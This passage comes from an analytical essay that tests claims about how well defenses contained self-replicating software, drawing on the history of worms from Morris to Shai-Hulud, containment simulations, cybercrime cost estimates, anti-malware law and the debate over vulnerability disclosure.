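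The researchers recorded 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer and thought the true number was higher. The Code Red worm of 2001 had infected more machines, about 359,000, but the number infected took 37 minutes to double. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each target before infecting it, while Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message and needed no reply.

In the threshold model, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that cleaning alone could have stopped Slammer only if machines stayed infected for less than about 12 seconds on average. Human administrators could not clean machines nearly that fast. Within an hour, many of them had started blocking the port Slammer used, which is a fast response by Kurzweil's standard. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the blocking relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm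 had already reached almost every machine it could infect.

Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it was easy to recognize and little essential traffic used its port. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. A version that stopped sending probes after ten minutes might have gone unidentified for hours or days, with tens of thousands of machines still under an attacker's control.

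Slammer disrupted bank machines, airline flights and an emergency call center's data terminals, but it contained no code to destroy data. Moore and colleagues thought a destructive worm, or one that attacked more widely used software, would probably have done far more damage. The response came too late to prevent these disruptions. The damage was limited largely because the worm's author had not written a more harmful program, which supports Murray's explanation of why viruses have done relatively little harm more than it supports Kurzweil's.

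Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), estimated how quickly defenses must react to contain a worm. They simulated one like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected machine. They counted a defense as completely effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks. In the most favorable case, where every uninfected machine took part and received each warning at the same moment, blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes. Filtering by the worm's signature allowed two hours, because one signature blocks every copy, while a list of addresses must grow with each new infection.

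Faster worms left much less time. At 1,000 probes a second, the system had to react within two minutes even with signature filtering. Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second from each machine in its early phase, but it had only about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find. These differences nearly cancel out, so two minutes is also a reasonable estimate for Slammer, and IBM's 40 minutes for Melissa would have been far too long.

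A fast reaction is not enough if the filters cover too little of the Internet. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at the edges of three quarters of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept that share below 5 percent.

Even filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 percent against a worm sending 100 probes a second, however quickly the filters reacted. These filters covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but the worm spread through the remaining 0.3 percent. The researchers concluded that containment would have to be automatic, begin within minutes and cover nearly all Internet paths, and that this would require extensive cooperation among providers.

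The simulations show that a fast worm is hard to stop after its release, but a defense already in place does not have to react. Six months before the Slammer outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used. If every owner had installed it, Slammer could not have spread. But owners were often slow to install patches, even when they had an obvious reason to hurry. After Code Red, it took 16 days for most of the affected machines to be patched, and thousands still lacked the patch six weeks later.

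Another defense that works in advance is a limit on how often a computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. Ordinary users would rarely notice it. If every computer had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. At a tenth of its speed, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds. That is still too fast for people to respond, but it would give an automatic filter more time.

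### When the defense causes the damage

Cohen saw in 1984 that cleaning a running system might fail unless the cleaning program spread faster than the virus, because the virus could reinfect cleaned programs. Ten years later, Kephart proposed a "kill signal". A computer that found a virus on itself would remove it and send its neighbors a warning with the virus's signature. Infected neighbors would do the same, while clean ones would store the signature without passing it on. The signal would therefore follow the virus's path and stop where the virus had stopped. IBM had only modeled the idea, and Kephart wanted more research on how to contain a false signal caused by a bug, a mistaken detection or sabotage.

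In August 2003 somebody released a much cruder version of the idea, a worm called Welchia or Nachi. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, which had appeared a week earlier. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and then searched for more machines to infect. Its author programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

However, Welchia sent out so many probes that it clogged networks, including some where Blaster had caused little trouble. In September it infected computers at the US State Department, whose system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours. Kephart's signal would have stopped at clean machines, but Welchia lacked this limit. It also changed and restarted computers without their owners' permission, so the owners couldn't test the patch first or choose a convenient time. Welchia shows that a self-replicating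 remedy can do harm even when it removes its target, although a design closer to Kephart's might have done better.

A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, not a self-replicating program, crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The firm's Falcon software monitors computers for suspicious behavior, and the firm regularly sends it new data about what to look for. The data in this update contained an error, which CrowdStrike's checking software missed because of a separate bug. Falcon tried to read a value that was not there and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

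CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then affected 8.5 million Windows computers, more than a hundred times the number researchers had seen Slammer infect. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks also lost systems. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time.

Falcon's failure only partly resembles an autoimmune disease, the danger that Joy saw in Drexler's active shield. Falcon broke, and it had enough control over the computer to crash everything else, but it did not mistake a healthy program for a hostile one. Kephart had worried more about that kind of mistake. He pointed out that a body can usually attack anything unfamiliar without much harm, but that computer users install unfamiliar programs all the time. A false alarm could make them delete good software or stop using antivirus protection,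 so it might do much more harm than the virus.

The immune-system metaphor is also misleading about how the defense is organized. Each vertebrate has its own immune system, and Kephart wanted each computer to have one too. He thought it would be ludicrous for a central agency to find and distribute a cure for every new cold. But antivirus firms have largely kept the central model, in which laboratories analyze samples and send the results to everyone. This is more like a public health service that can vaccinate millions of people in an hour. Such speed is a great advantage when an update is good, but it spreads faulty updates just as quickly.

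In 2003 Moore and colleagues doubted that hundreds of thousands of organizations would trust a central authority to install security updates automatically. By 2024 many large organizations gave CrowdStrike that kind of trust and got faster protection in return. After a faulty update caused the 2024 outage, the firm began releasing these updates in stages, so that a faulty one would reach only a few machines before somebody noticed. Machines in the later stages now wait longer for protection against a new attack.

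## What happened to self-replicating software, and what malware costs

Premise 1 is that people contained self-replicating software at a cost that is small compared with the benefit of computing. "Contained" could mean that the networks survived, that replicating programs became rare, or that the total harm stayed small. Each can be true without the others, since networks can survive while worms are everywhere, and online crime can be expensive in a year without a large worm. Kurzweil relied mainly on the survival of the networks and on the ratio of damage to benefit. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also wrote that the danger from malicious software was then "mostly at a nuisance level".

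### Whether the networks survived

No program has caused the long worldwide stoppage that Cohen feared in 1984. Kurzweil (2006) was right that nobody had taken down the Internet as a whole, but parts of it have failed. During the November 1988 worm outbreak, the agency that ran the American military's network disconnected it from the rest of the Internet, and in 2003 the Slammer worm left most Internet users in South Korea without service for hours.

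The Internet has also become harder to stop, because an attacker would now have to disable far more equipment to disrupt everyone. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, wrote that it had grown from two exchange points, where separate networks join, to more than 1,100, and from 13 root servers, which computers rely on to find the address behind a name, to 600. He also cited research on networks with a few very well-connected hubs, which found that losing 5 to 15 percent of the hubs at once could crash the whole system. The Internet is therefore robust against accidents but less so against a well-planned attack.

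The networks' survival is only weak evidence that the defenses were good, because most attackers need the Internet too. A thief who empties bank accounts online would lose his income if the network stopped. Only a state at war, or someone who wanted destruction for its own sake, would gain from a long worldwide outage, and the state would probably lose its own service as well. Premise 1 is true if "contained" means that the networks survived, but they might have survived even with fairly poor defenses.

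### The main outbreaks, 1988 to 2017

Self-replicating programs were common in the years around 2000. The table lists the best-known worms apart from Slammer. The damage figures for ILOVEYOU and Code Red are at best rough estimates from Computer Economics, a research firm, which counted cleanup and lost working time.

| Worm | Start | Computers infected | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | about 6,000 | $100,000 to $10 million |
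| ILOVEYOU | 4 May 2000 | millions | $8.75 billion |
| Code Red | July 2001 | about 359,000 | $2.6 billion |
| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | at least 8 million | no reliable estimate |
| Conficker | November 2008 | 9 to 15 million | no reliable estimate |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | more than 200,000 | up to $10 billion |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | no reliable count | about $10 billion |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the 1988 worm and apparently meant it to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it stayed even if there was one. This was a miscalculation, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess, but it would have been about a tenth of the Internet at the time. By share of machines, this was the closest any program came to what Cohen had described.

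ILOVEYOU spread through an attachment that people opened themselves, so it needed no hidden flaw. The other worms from Code Red onward used flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft had released a patch for each flaw between three weeks and four months before the worm appeared, but many owners had not installed it.

The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the damage. Conficker infected at least 9 million computers, but its makers did little with them, partly because a coalition of companies and researchers blocked most of the web addresses from which the worm could receive instructions. The coalition could not clean the infected machines, and many stayed infected for years.

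NotPetya did far more damage, probably while infecting far fewer machines. It spread from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It demanded a ransom, but paying could not restore the data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. It recovered the records that controlled access to its network only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, leaving a clean copy there. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

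WannaCry, which struck six weeks earlier, might also have been worse without luck. It locked computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. A British researcher noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address to study the worm. Copies that could reach the address then stopped spreading. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives $10 billion as the high end of the estimates for WannaCry.

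These outbreaks support William Murray's view at least as much as Kurzweil's. Murray holds that attackers do less harm than they could. Conficker's makers controlled millions of computers and could have erased them, but did not. NotPetya's makers did choose to destroy data, and Maersk's recovery depended on a power cut.

### Why worms declined after 2004

In 2003 and early 2004, a major new worm appeared every few months. For the next four years, no worm that broke into Windows computers by itself came close to Blaster's scale. Much of this decline was due to Service Pack 2, an update for Windows XP that Microsoft released in August 2004.

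The update turned on a firewall by default, which usually blocked probes from strangers' computers. It also prompted users to accept automatic updates, which shortened the time between a patch's release and its installation. Many worms had sent a program more data than it could hold, so that some of the data ended up running as instructions. On computers with suitable chips, Windows could now mark an area of memory as data only and prevent anything stored there from running. Later versions also shuffled where programs were placed in memory, which made their locations harder for an attacker to predict.

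A default firewall matters so much because a worm that tries addresses at random grows in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. If 100 million computers share a flaw and firewalls hide 95 percent of them, the worm grows at a twentieth of the speed it would without them, so a doubling time of 10 minutes becomes 200 minutes. Even if it finds every exposed machine, it infects 5 million instead of 100 million, and automatic updates reduce that number while the worm is still spreading.

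This happened without software becoming any less uniform, though security experts had blamed its uniformity for the worms. According to Healey, cascading failures had become far more likely in simulations once 43 percent of machines shared an exploitable flaw. Windows ran on a much larger share of machines than that both before and after 2004.

None of these defenses had to recognize a worm or respond to one. The decline owed more to changes defenders had made beforehand than to the speed with which they answered each new threat, which Kurzweil credited. It still counts as a success for technical defense, and it is the part of the record most favorable to him.

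Criminals' preferences changed at about the same time. A worm that floods networks with probes attracts attention, so criminals who want to steal passwords or rent out hijacked computers do better with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under their control. A botnet can grow through infected web pages and e-mail attachments, without any program that copies itself. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, describes botnets as shared infrastructure for many different crimes.

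It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to defense and how much to this change in taste. Conficker suggests that defense was not the whole explanation. It infected millions of computers four years after firewalls were turned on by default, partly by spreading on USB sticks and inside organizations, where computers accepted connections from one another. Large worms were still possible, so they were rare partly because few people wanted to release them.

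### The return of the worm in 2025

In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, a public registry of reusable code in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Programmers install packages from the registry instead of writing everything themselves, and those packages in turn install others. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the worm had infected at least 187 packages, including several from CrowdStrike, the security firm behind the faulty update of 2024.

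When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm stole passwords and access keys and published them on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If it found a key that let the programmer publish npm packages, it added itself to those packages and published the new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could then spread the worm. It didn't have to break through a firewall, because its victims downloaded the package themselves.

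A second wave came in November. CyberScoop counted almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed code repositories in less than 24 hours, while SecurityWeek reported a higher package count in *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack*. The new version could erase the contents of a user's home directory if it found no way to spread further. None of the large Windows worms of 2001 to 2008 had done damage for that reason.

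A related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed it to a group called TeamPCP. On 11 May the group published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes. By the end of the day, the worm had spread to 169 npm packages and to PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. The worm's source code became public the next day, and others soon released their own copies. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* described a version that was more capable than its predecessors and could persist in programmers' tools.

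A few hundred packages are a tiny part of npm, which has more than two million. But some packages have far more programs depending on them than others, so the registry has hubs like those that kept older viruses circulating. Nobody has reliably estimated the total damage, and much of it may come later, from the use of stolen keys.

Shai-Hulud also makes the earlier success look less general. Automatic updates helped end the era of worms like Blaster by delivering new code quickly, without users having to act. A registry delivers new code in much the same way, as did the update system that NotPetya used. Installing every new version immediately made a computer safer from Blaster but more exposed to Shai-Hulud. Replicating programs became rare on ordinary PCs after 2004, with a few costly exceptions, but since 2025 they have been a recurring problem in the systems programmers use to share code.

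### What counts as damage

Most online crime today does not involve replication, and much of it doesn't even involve malware. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. Fraud accounts for 85 percent of the money, and the largest category is investment scams, at $8.6 billion. Malware, ransomware and botnets together account for only $65.5 million, or 0.3 percent. (Ransomware is malware that blocks access to a computer or its data until the owner pays.)

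That $65.5 million is certainly too low. The FBI notes that its ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, working time, wages, files and equipment, and that some victims report no amount. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* puts the estimated cost of a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 at £1.9 billion. That is more than thirty times the FBI's total for all three categories for the year.

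The larger total, by contrast, overstates what computers have cost society. A swindler who uses a messaging service to persuade a retired man to send him money could once have used the telephone or the post. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2019 sequel to the study by Anderson and colleagues, estimates that about half of all property crime now happens online and suggests that crime has moved there instead of falling. Only the additional crime is a cost of computing. Fraud also mostly moves money from one person to another, whereas the output lost when a factory sits idle is a loss to society as a whole.

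However, some fraud begins with hacking. The UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) includes an estimate by the consultancy Frontier Economics that data breaches led to about 8 percent of the annual cost of fraud in Britain, or £755 million. The consultancy called the estimate early and indicative. If it is roughly right, counting all fraud as damage from hacking would be a bigger error than leaving fraud out completely.

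Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion in 2025, seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Such multipliers are uncertain because people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it. If so, unreported losses are smaller on average than reported ones, and the multiplier is too high.

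Lukosiute and colleagues used surveys instead of complaint data where they could. The surveys ask a sample of people or businesses whether they have been victims. They estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of its output, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Of the $500 billion, individuals lose $200 billion, attacks and their aftermath cost businesses another $200 billion, and defense costs the remaining $100 billion.

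Even that wide interval depends on some bold assumptions. The survey of individuals covered only six types of crime, so the researchers had to divide the losses it found by those types' share of all cybercrime. Their table gives this share as 14 percent for 2024, but the formula beside the result uses 30 percent. With 14 percent, individual losses would be about $440 billion and the total about $740 billion. That total is still inside their interval and far below the $22.5 trillion from one model by the research organization RAND. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that RAND's models measured what attackers could conceivably destroy, not what they do destroy. For example, one model treated cornfields as exposed to hackers.

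### Two British estimates

The British government's summary gives a similar share of output, but for a narrower set of costs. The consultancy KPMG estimated that significant cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of GDP. It defined a significant attack as a successful one that cost at least £500, and estimated the average cost at almost £195,000. Another consultancy estimated separately that the theft of intellectual property may cost between £1 billion and £8.5 billion. The government warns against adding the figures together because their methods differ.

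KPMG's data came mainly from the United States, and a British survey leads to a much lower estimate. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, 43 percent of British businesses reported a breach or attack in the 2025 survey. Of these, 16 percent suffered a harmful outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages £568 across all British businesses. The researchers assumed that all the incidents in a year cost three times as much as the worst one, which brings the total for 1.43 million businesses to about £2.4 billion, or 0.08 percent of GDP.

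KPMG's estimate is six times as high. The survey probably misses much of the cost, because it obtained cost figures from fewer than 80 large businesses, and a few very large companies may bear much of the damage. The Jaguar Land Rover attack alone cost nearly as much as the survey's estimate for all British businesses combined. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*, the national statistics office found that the fall in car production after this attack reduced the country's GDP that month by 0.17 percent. Whether an estimate is above or below a thousandth of GDP may depend largely on how it treats such rare, expensive attacks.

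### When defense costs more than the crime

Premise 1 does not specify whether the cost of antivirus software, firewalls and security staff should be counted. Anderson and colleagues included it, defining the cost to society as the sum of direct losses, such as money taken from an account, indirect losses, such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defense.

For crimes that exist only because of computers, the researchers found that direct losses were only tens of pence or cents per person a year, but that indirect and defense costs might be ten or more times what the criminals earned. For example, a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on preventing spam probably exceeded a billion dollars. In a talk, Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, summarized the 2012 results as 10 cents per person for cybercrime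 in the narrow sense and about $100 for defense.

The gap is smaller in the 2019 sequel, where new computer crimes still cost tens of cents per person but defense costs tens of dollars. The defense figure also covers older frauds that computers have transformed, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Clayton's closing slide, which Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reproduced, also states that people spend more on defense than they lose. Both studies recommend spending less on prevention and more on catching criminals.

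The low losses may be a result of the high spending. But the comparison still counts against a simple reading of premise 1, because the damage alone leaves out most of the cost of keeping it low. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2025* puts the British security industry's revenue at £13.2 billion, almost as much as KPMG's estimate for the attacks themselves. The two sums overlap where victims pay security firms to clean up, and some of the revenue comes from exports.

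### Testing the one-tenth of 1 percent

The figure Kurzweil gave in 2000 was for self-replicating software, so worms are the fairest test of it. The damage estimates for ILOVEYOU, Code Red, WannaCry and NotPetya add up to about $31 billion. Even if all other worms and viruses since 2000 did twice that much damage, the average would be less than $4 billion a year. That would be under a tenth of 1 percent of the value of computing if computing were worth $4 trillion a year worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the output of the American digital economy alone at $2.6 trillion in 2022, so Kurzweil's claim is very likely true for an average year.

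It is more doubtful for the worst years. In 2000, ILOVEYOU alone would have required a benefit of $8.75 trillion, about a quarter of world output. WannaCry and NotPetya would have required about the same share in 2017, if each did $10 billion of damage. Computers may have been worth that much in 2017, but that is hard to believe of 2000, when most people in the world had never used the Internet.

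The claim is much weaker if it covers all online crime. The table below compares four measures of the yearly American cost with three measures of the benefit. The figure for the digital economy covers goods and services that people pay for, such as software and Internet access, and leaves out most of the value of free services.

To estimate that value, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for money. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Multiplied by 267 million adults, this is $4.7 trillion, although this treats the median as the average. The last column uses the whole American economy, about $30 trillion, as a very generous measure of what computing contributes.

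| Yearly cost in the United States | Share of digital economy | Share of search engines' value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, ransomware and botnet losses reported to the FBI: $65.5 million | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| All losses reported to the FBI: $20.9 billion | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| American share of the total by Lukosiute and colleagues, including defense: $132 billion | 5.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
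| Consumer Federation of America's estimate, without defense: $148 billion | 5.7% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The figures come from different years and allow only order-of-magnitude comparisons. Reported malware losses are far below Kurzweil's limit of 0.1 percent by any measure. Total reported losses are below it only if the entire economy is counted as a benefit of computing, and the two largest estimates exceed it even then. His looser 2006 claim, that the benefit was hundreds of times greater than the damage, holds for reported losses. It holds for the larger estimates only if the benefit is far greater than the digital economy or search engines alone.

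The studies by Anderson and colleagues lead to the same result. If new computer crimes cost 50 cents per person a year and defense costs $50, Kurzweil's ratio requires a benefit of $500 per person when only the crimes count as harm, which is easy to believe. When defense spending counts too, the ratio requires more than $50,000, which was more than the British economy produced per person in 2019.

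GDP also overstates the benefit because antivirus sales count as output, just as game sales do. If attacks double and firms buy twice as much protection, the digital economy grows although nobody is better off.

Even at the highest percentage in the table, the cost is less than 6 percent of the narrowest measure of the benefit, and Anderson and colleagues noted that society may gain on balance even if the cost of crime rises. Premise 1 is therefore sound if "small" means too small to outweigh the benefits of computing. But the figure of one-tenth of 1 percent covers only replicating programs and excludes the cost of defense. Most of what people now lose to online crime has little to do with self-replication, which is what made Joy's germs and nanomachines frightening.

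### Whether defenders are gaining

Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, argued in 2026 that defenders may finally be gaining on attackers, especially in software security. A low cost today would be less reassuring if attackers were steadily pulling ahead. Much of Aspen Digital's evidence comes from Veracode, which tests its customers' applications for flaws. About 80 percent of applications still have at least one flaw, but more than half now have no obvious major flaw, compared with less than a quarter in 2010. The improvement has accelerated, from about one percentage point a year before 2020 to four since 2025.

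Defenders are also repairing serious flaws faster. Cobalt, which organizations hire to try to break into their systems, found that its customers took 112 days to fix the most serious problems in 2017 and 37 days in 2024. The share of its findings that were serious fell from 20 to 11 percent. Both companies' customers pay for security testing, so they are probably more careful than the average organization. This affects the absolute figures more than the trends, but hospitals and small firms may not have improved as much.

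The main evidence on the other side is the growth of security debt, meaning known flaws that an organization has left open for more than a year. The share of applications with security debt rose from 42 to 49 percent. Debt can grow even while repairs speed up. A team that goes from fixing 100 flaws a month to 110 will still fall behind if it finds 120. Aspen Digital blames much of the delay on companies that assign programmers to new features instead of repairs.

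Attackers have sped up too. The typical age of the newly disclosed flaws they use fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. Cobalt's customers cut their repair time by 75 days over roughly the same period, yet it went from less than twice the attackers' figure to more than seven times that figure. The two sets of figures cover different flaws, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why faster patching may not feel like progress to the people doing it.

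The number of zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers know about and defenders do not) in use each year rose from about 30 before 2020 to about 85, and this rise can support either side. Aspen Digital takes it as good news, because zero-days are expensive and attackers would prefer to keep using old flaws if they still worked. But Healey proposed in 2021 that a rise in zero-days might show that attackers were increasing their advantage, if the zero-days also lasted longer. Deciding between these readings would require data on what attackers pay for a successful break-in over time, and nobody publishes reliable figures.

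Healey mainly argued that attackers have had the advantage across the Internet as a whole for decades. He distinguished this from a contest between one attacker and one target, which a good defender can win. Across the whole system, an attacker can find one flaw and use it against many organizations, each of which has to defend itself separately. In the SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in 2020, a single break-in at a software supplier directly affected 18,000 organizations. Healey traced the problem to the Internet's original design, which put availability before security, and noted that a 1991 expert report had already described the advantage as heavily on the attacker's side. Most of the reasons the report gave still applied thirty years later, after trillions of dollars of spending.

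He did see improvement in some areas. In 2016 victims took months or more to discover nearly 70 percent of breaches and found only about a quarter within days, but by 2020 these proportions had reversed. He suspected that this was largely due to ransomware, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim about the attack. Faster discovery of this kind doesn't show that defenders got better at detecting breaches.

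By 2025 Healey had become more hopeful. In *Schneier on Security's Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier reported on measures that Healey had compiled with Tarang Jain. They showed that software had improved substantially and attacks had become substantially harder, but the consequences of attacks had not improved in the same way. Healey thought the growing difficulty might be driving out weaker criminals and leaving "fewer but fiercer predators". This fits the British evidence, in which one attack on a carmaker was large enough to affect the national accounts.

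Healey argues that attackers have the advantage, yet the damage has stayed small compared with the benefit of computing. Part of his explanation is that criminals long had few ways to turn access to a computer into money. Cryptocurrencies removed much of this limit by giving criminals a convenient way to collect ransoms, so ransomware could spread without defenses getting any worse. Healey cites an estimate that some common criminal businesses cost about $3,800 a month to run and could bring in up to $1 million.

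## Whether defense succeeded without restraint, secrecy or regulation

Healey attributes the low damage partly to what attackers could gain, whereas premise 2 attributes it to technical defense. Kurzweil's main evidence for premise 2 was that nobody had proposed giving up computers or the Internet, so the survival of software does not show that a serious proposal for restraint failed.

### What restraint would mean for software

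Joy's model was the renunciation of biological weapons. The 1972 treaty bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but researchers may still keep small amounts to develop vaccines. The equivalent for computers would be a ban on writing or releasing viruses that did not restrict other programming.

A software company that followed the principle behind the Foresight Institute's guideline for nanotechnologists would leave out features that let a program start or spread without anyone choosing to run it.

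Software makers have mostly followed an unwritten rule against products that copy themselves from one customer's machine to the next. The useful worm that John Shoch built at Xerox in 1980 had few successors, and companies send out programs from central servers instead. They gave up little, because a server can reach millions of machines and is easier to control than a worm. This restraint didn't contain destructive viruses, because their writers ignored it, but it let defenders treat almost any program that spread by itself as hostile.

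Armed forces still use isolation, which Cohen rejected as impractical for ordinary users. They keep their most secret networks physically separate from the Internet because they judged that antivirus software and patches were not enough to protect those networks.

### Laws against writing and releasing viruses

When Robert Morris released his worm in 1988, the United States already had a law against breaking into computers, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A jury convicted him in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorization. Under this ruling, someone who releases a worm can be guilty even if it spreads much further than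 intended, which is the kind of accident that worried Joy.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made it a crime to change the contents of a computer without permission. In 1995 a court sentenced Christopher Pile, who wrote two destructive viruses, to 18 months in prison under the act. The Philippines had no comparable law when ILOVEYOU appeared in May 2000. Prosecutors there dropped their case against Onel de Guzman, a former student who admitted many years later to writing ILOVEYOU.

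These laws punish people for breaking in or doing damage. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime that about 80 countries have joined, also covers the tools. Members agree to outlaw making, selling or distributing a program designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends it to be used for that. The article exempts authorized testing and protection, so an antivirus researcher can still write a virus in a laboratory. As in the biological weapons treaty, what is banned depends on its purpose. The article is weaker than that treaty because a country can opt out of most of it, and Russia and China have not joined the convention.

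It is hard to know how many viruses these laws prevented. The risk of prison may have discouraged students like Morris, and amateurs did become a smaller part of the problem after the early 2000s, but by then criminals had also found ways to make money from malware. The law has had little effect on attackers whose governments protect them. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and none of them has stood trial. Criminal law is therefore a poor alternative explanation for why the harm from viruses has been mild overall. However, it was in force in the United States for almost all of the period Kurzweil described, so he could not show that defense would have worked as well without it.

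### Features that software makers withdrew

Microsoft introduced AutoRun with Windows 95 as a convenience that could start a program from an inserted disc without asking the user. It later worked with some USB sticks too, and Conficker used it to spread between computers. Microsoft removed it for USB sticks in Windows 7 in 2009 and sent the same change to older versions in February 2011. Microsoft reported that within a few months, infections on Windows XP by malware that used AutoRun had fallen by more than half.

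Macros took much longer to restrict. The Melissa virus spread in 1999 through a macro, a small program inside a Word document, and later versions of Office warned users about macros or disabled some of them. But many businesses relied on macros for everyday work, and Microsoft began blocking them by default in files from the Internet only in 2022. The security firm Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced its changes and began to introduce them. Many attackers switched to other kinds of files.

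Phones went furthest in restricting which programs could run. Since Apple opened its App Store in 2008, an ordinary iPhone has run only programs with a valid digital signature, which proves who issued a program and that nobody has altered it. The first known iPhone worm, in November 2009, infected only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions and left a default password unchanged. The drawback was that Apple alone decided which programs people could install. European competition law has since forced it to allow other app stores.

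Such measures count as restraint if they stop people from making or offering something, but not if they only protect against it once it exists.

| Measure | What people stopped making or offering | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Patches and antivirus programs | Nothing | Ordinary defense |
| Laws against breaking in and doing damage | Nothing | Ordinary defense, through deterrence |
| Article 6 of the Budapest Convention | Tools made for computer crime | Fine-grained relinquishment |
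| AutoRun removed for USB sticks | Programs that start by themselves | Fine-grained relinquishment |
| Internet macros blocked by default | Easy use of macros from strangers | Partial relinquishment, since users can reverse it |
| Only signed programs on iPhones | Free choice of programs | Relinquishment of a feature, combined with screening |

The Windows firewall of 2004 is a borderline case. It is a classic defensive tool, but turning it on by default also removed some of the early Internet's openness to strangers.

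Kurzweil would probably have accepted everything in the table. He had endorsed fine-grained relinquishment since 2000, and in 2005 he described safety regulations as essentially a form of it. He could reply that premise 2 means only that people contained viruses without *broad* relinquishment, which is true.

But with this reply he concedes part of the argument. Joy's own example was a ban on weapons, and the record of computer viruses is no evidence against a ban of that size. It even includes some evidence for one, because removing AutoRun sacrificed little and apparently worked. The delay in restricting macros is evidence on the other side. It lasted 23 years, even though the danger was obvious and one company controlled the product, because too many customers had come to depend on macros.

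### Rescorla's case against publishing flaws

Security experts always disagreed about the openness in premise 3. They argued most about disclosure, which means publishing or reporting a vulnerability so that someone can fix it. Bruce Schneier defended publishing the details in *Debating Full Disclosure*. He argued that secrecy would work only if attackers could not find flaws themselves and if companies would spend money fixing flaws the public had never heard of, and he thought both assumptions were false.

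In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and publishing security flaws did any measurable good. He considered a case in which a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the software's maker releases a patch and an announcement together. Attackers then learn about the flaw and use it against people who have not yet installed the patch. Rescorla called the cost of these break-ins Cpub.

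If she keeps quiet, there may be no break-ins at all, because perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw. But an attacker may find it, with probability p, and use it secretly for a while at a cost of Cpriv. Eventually a victim notices, the maker releases a patch, and the public attacks follow as before. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if:

p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

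Suppose the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones another $5 million. Then publishing makes sense only if p is more than two thirds. If p is 10 percent, the secret attacks would have to cost more than $90 million for publishing to make sense.

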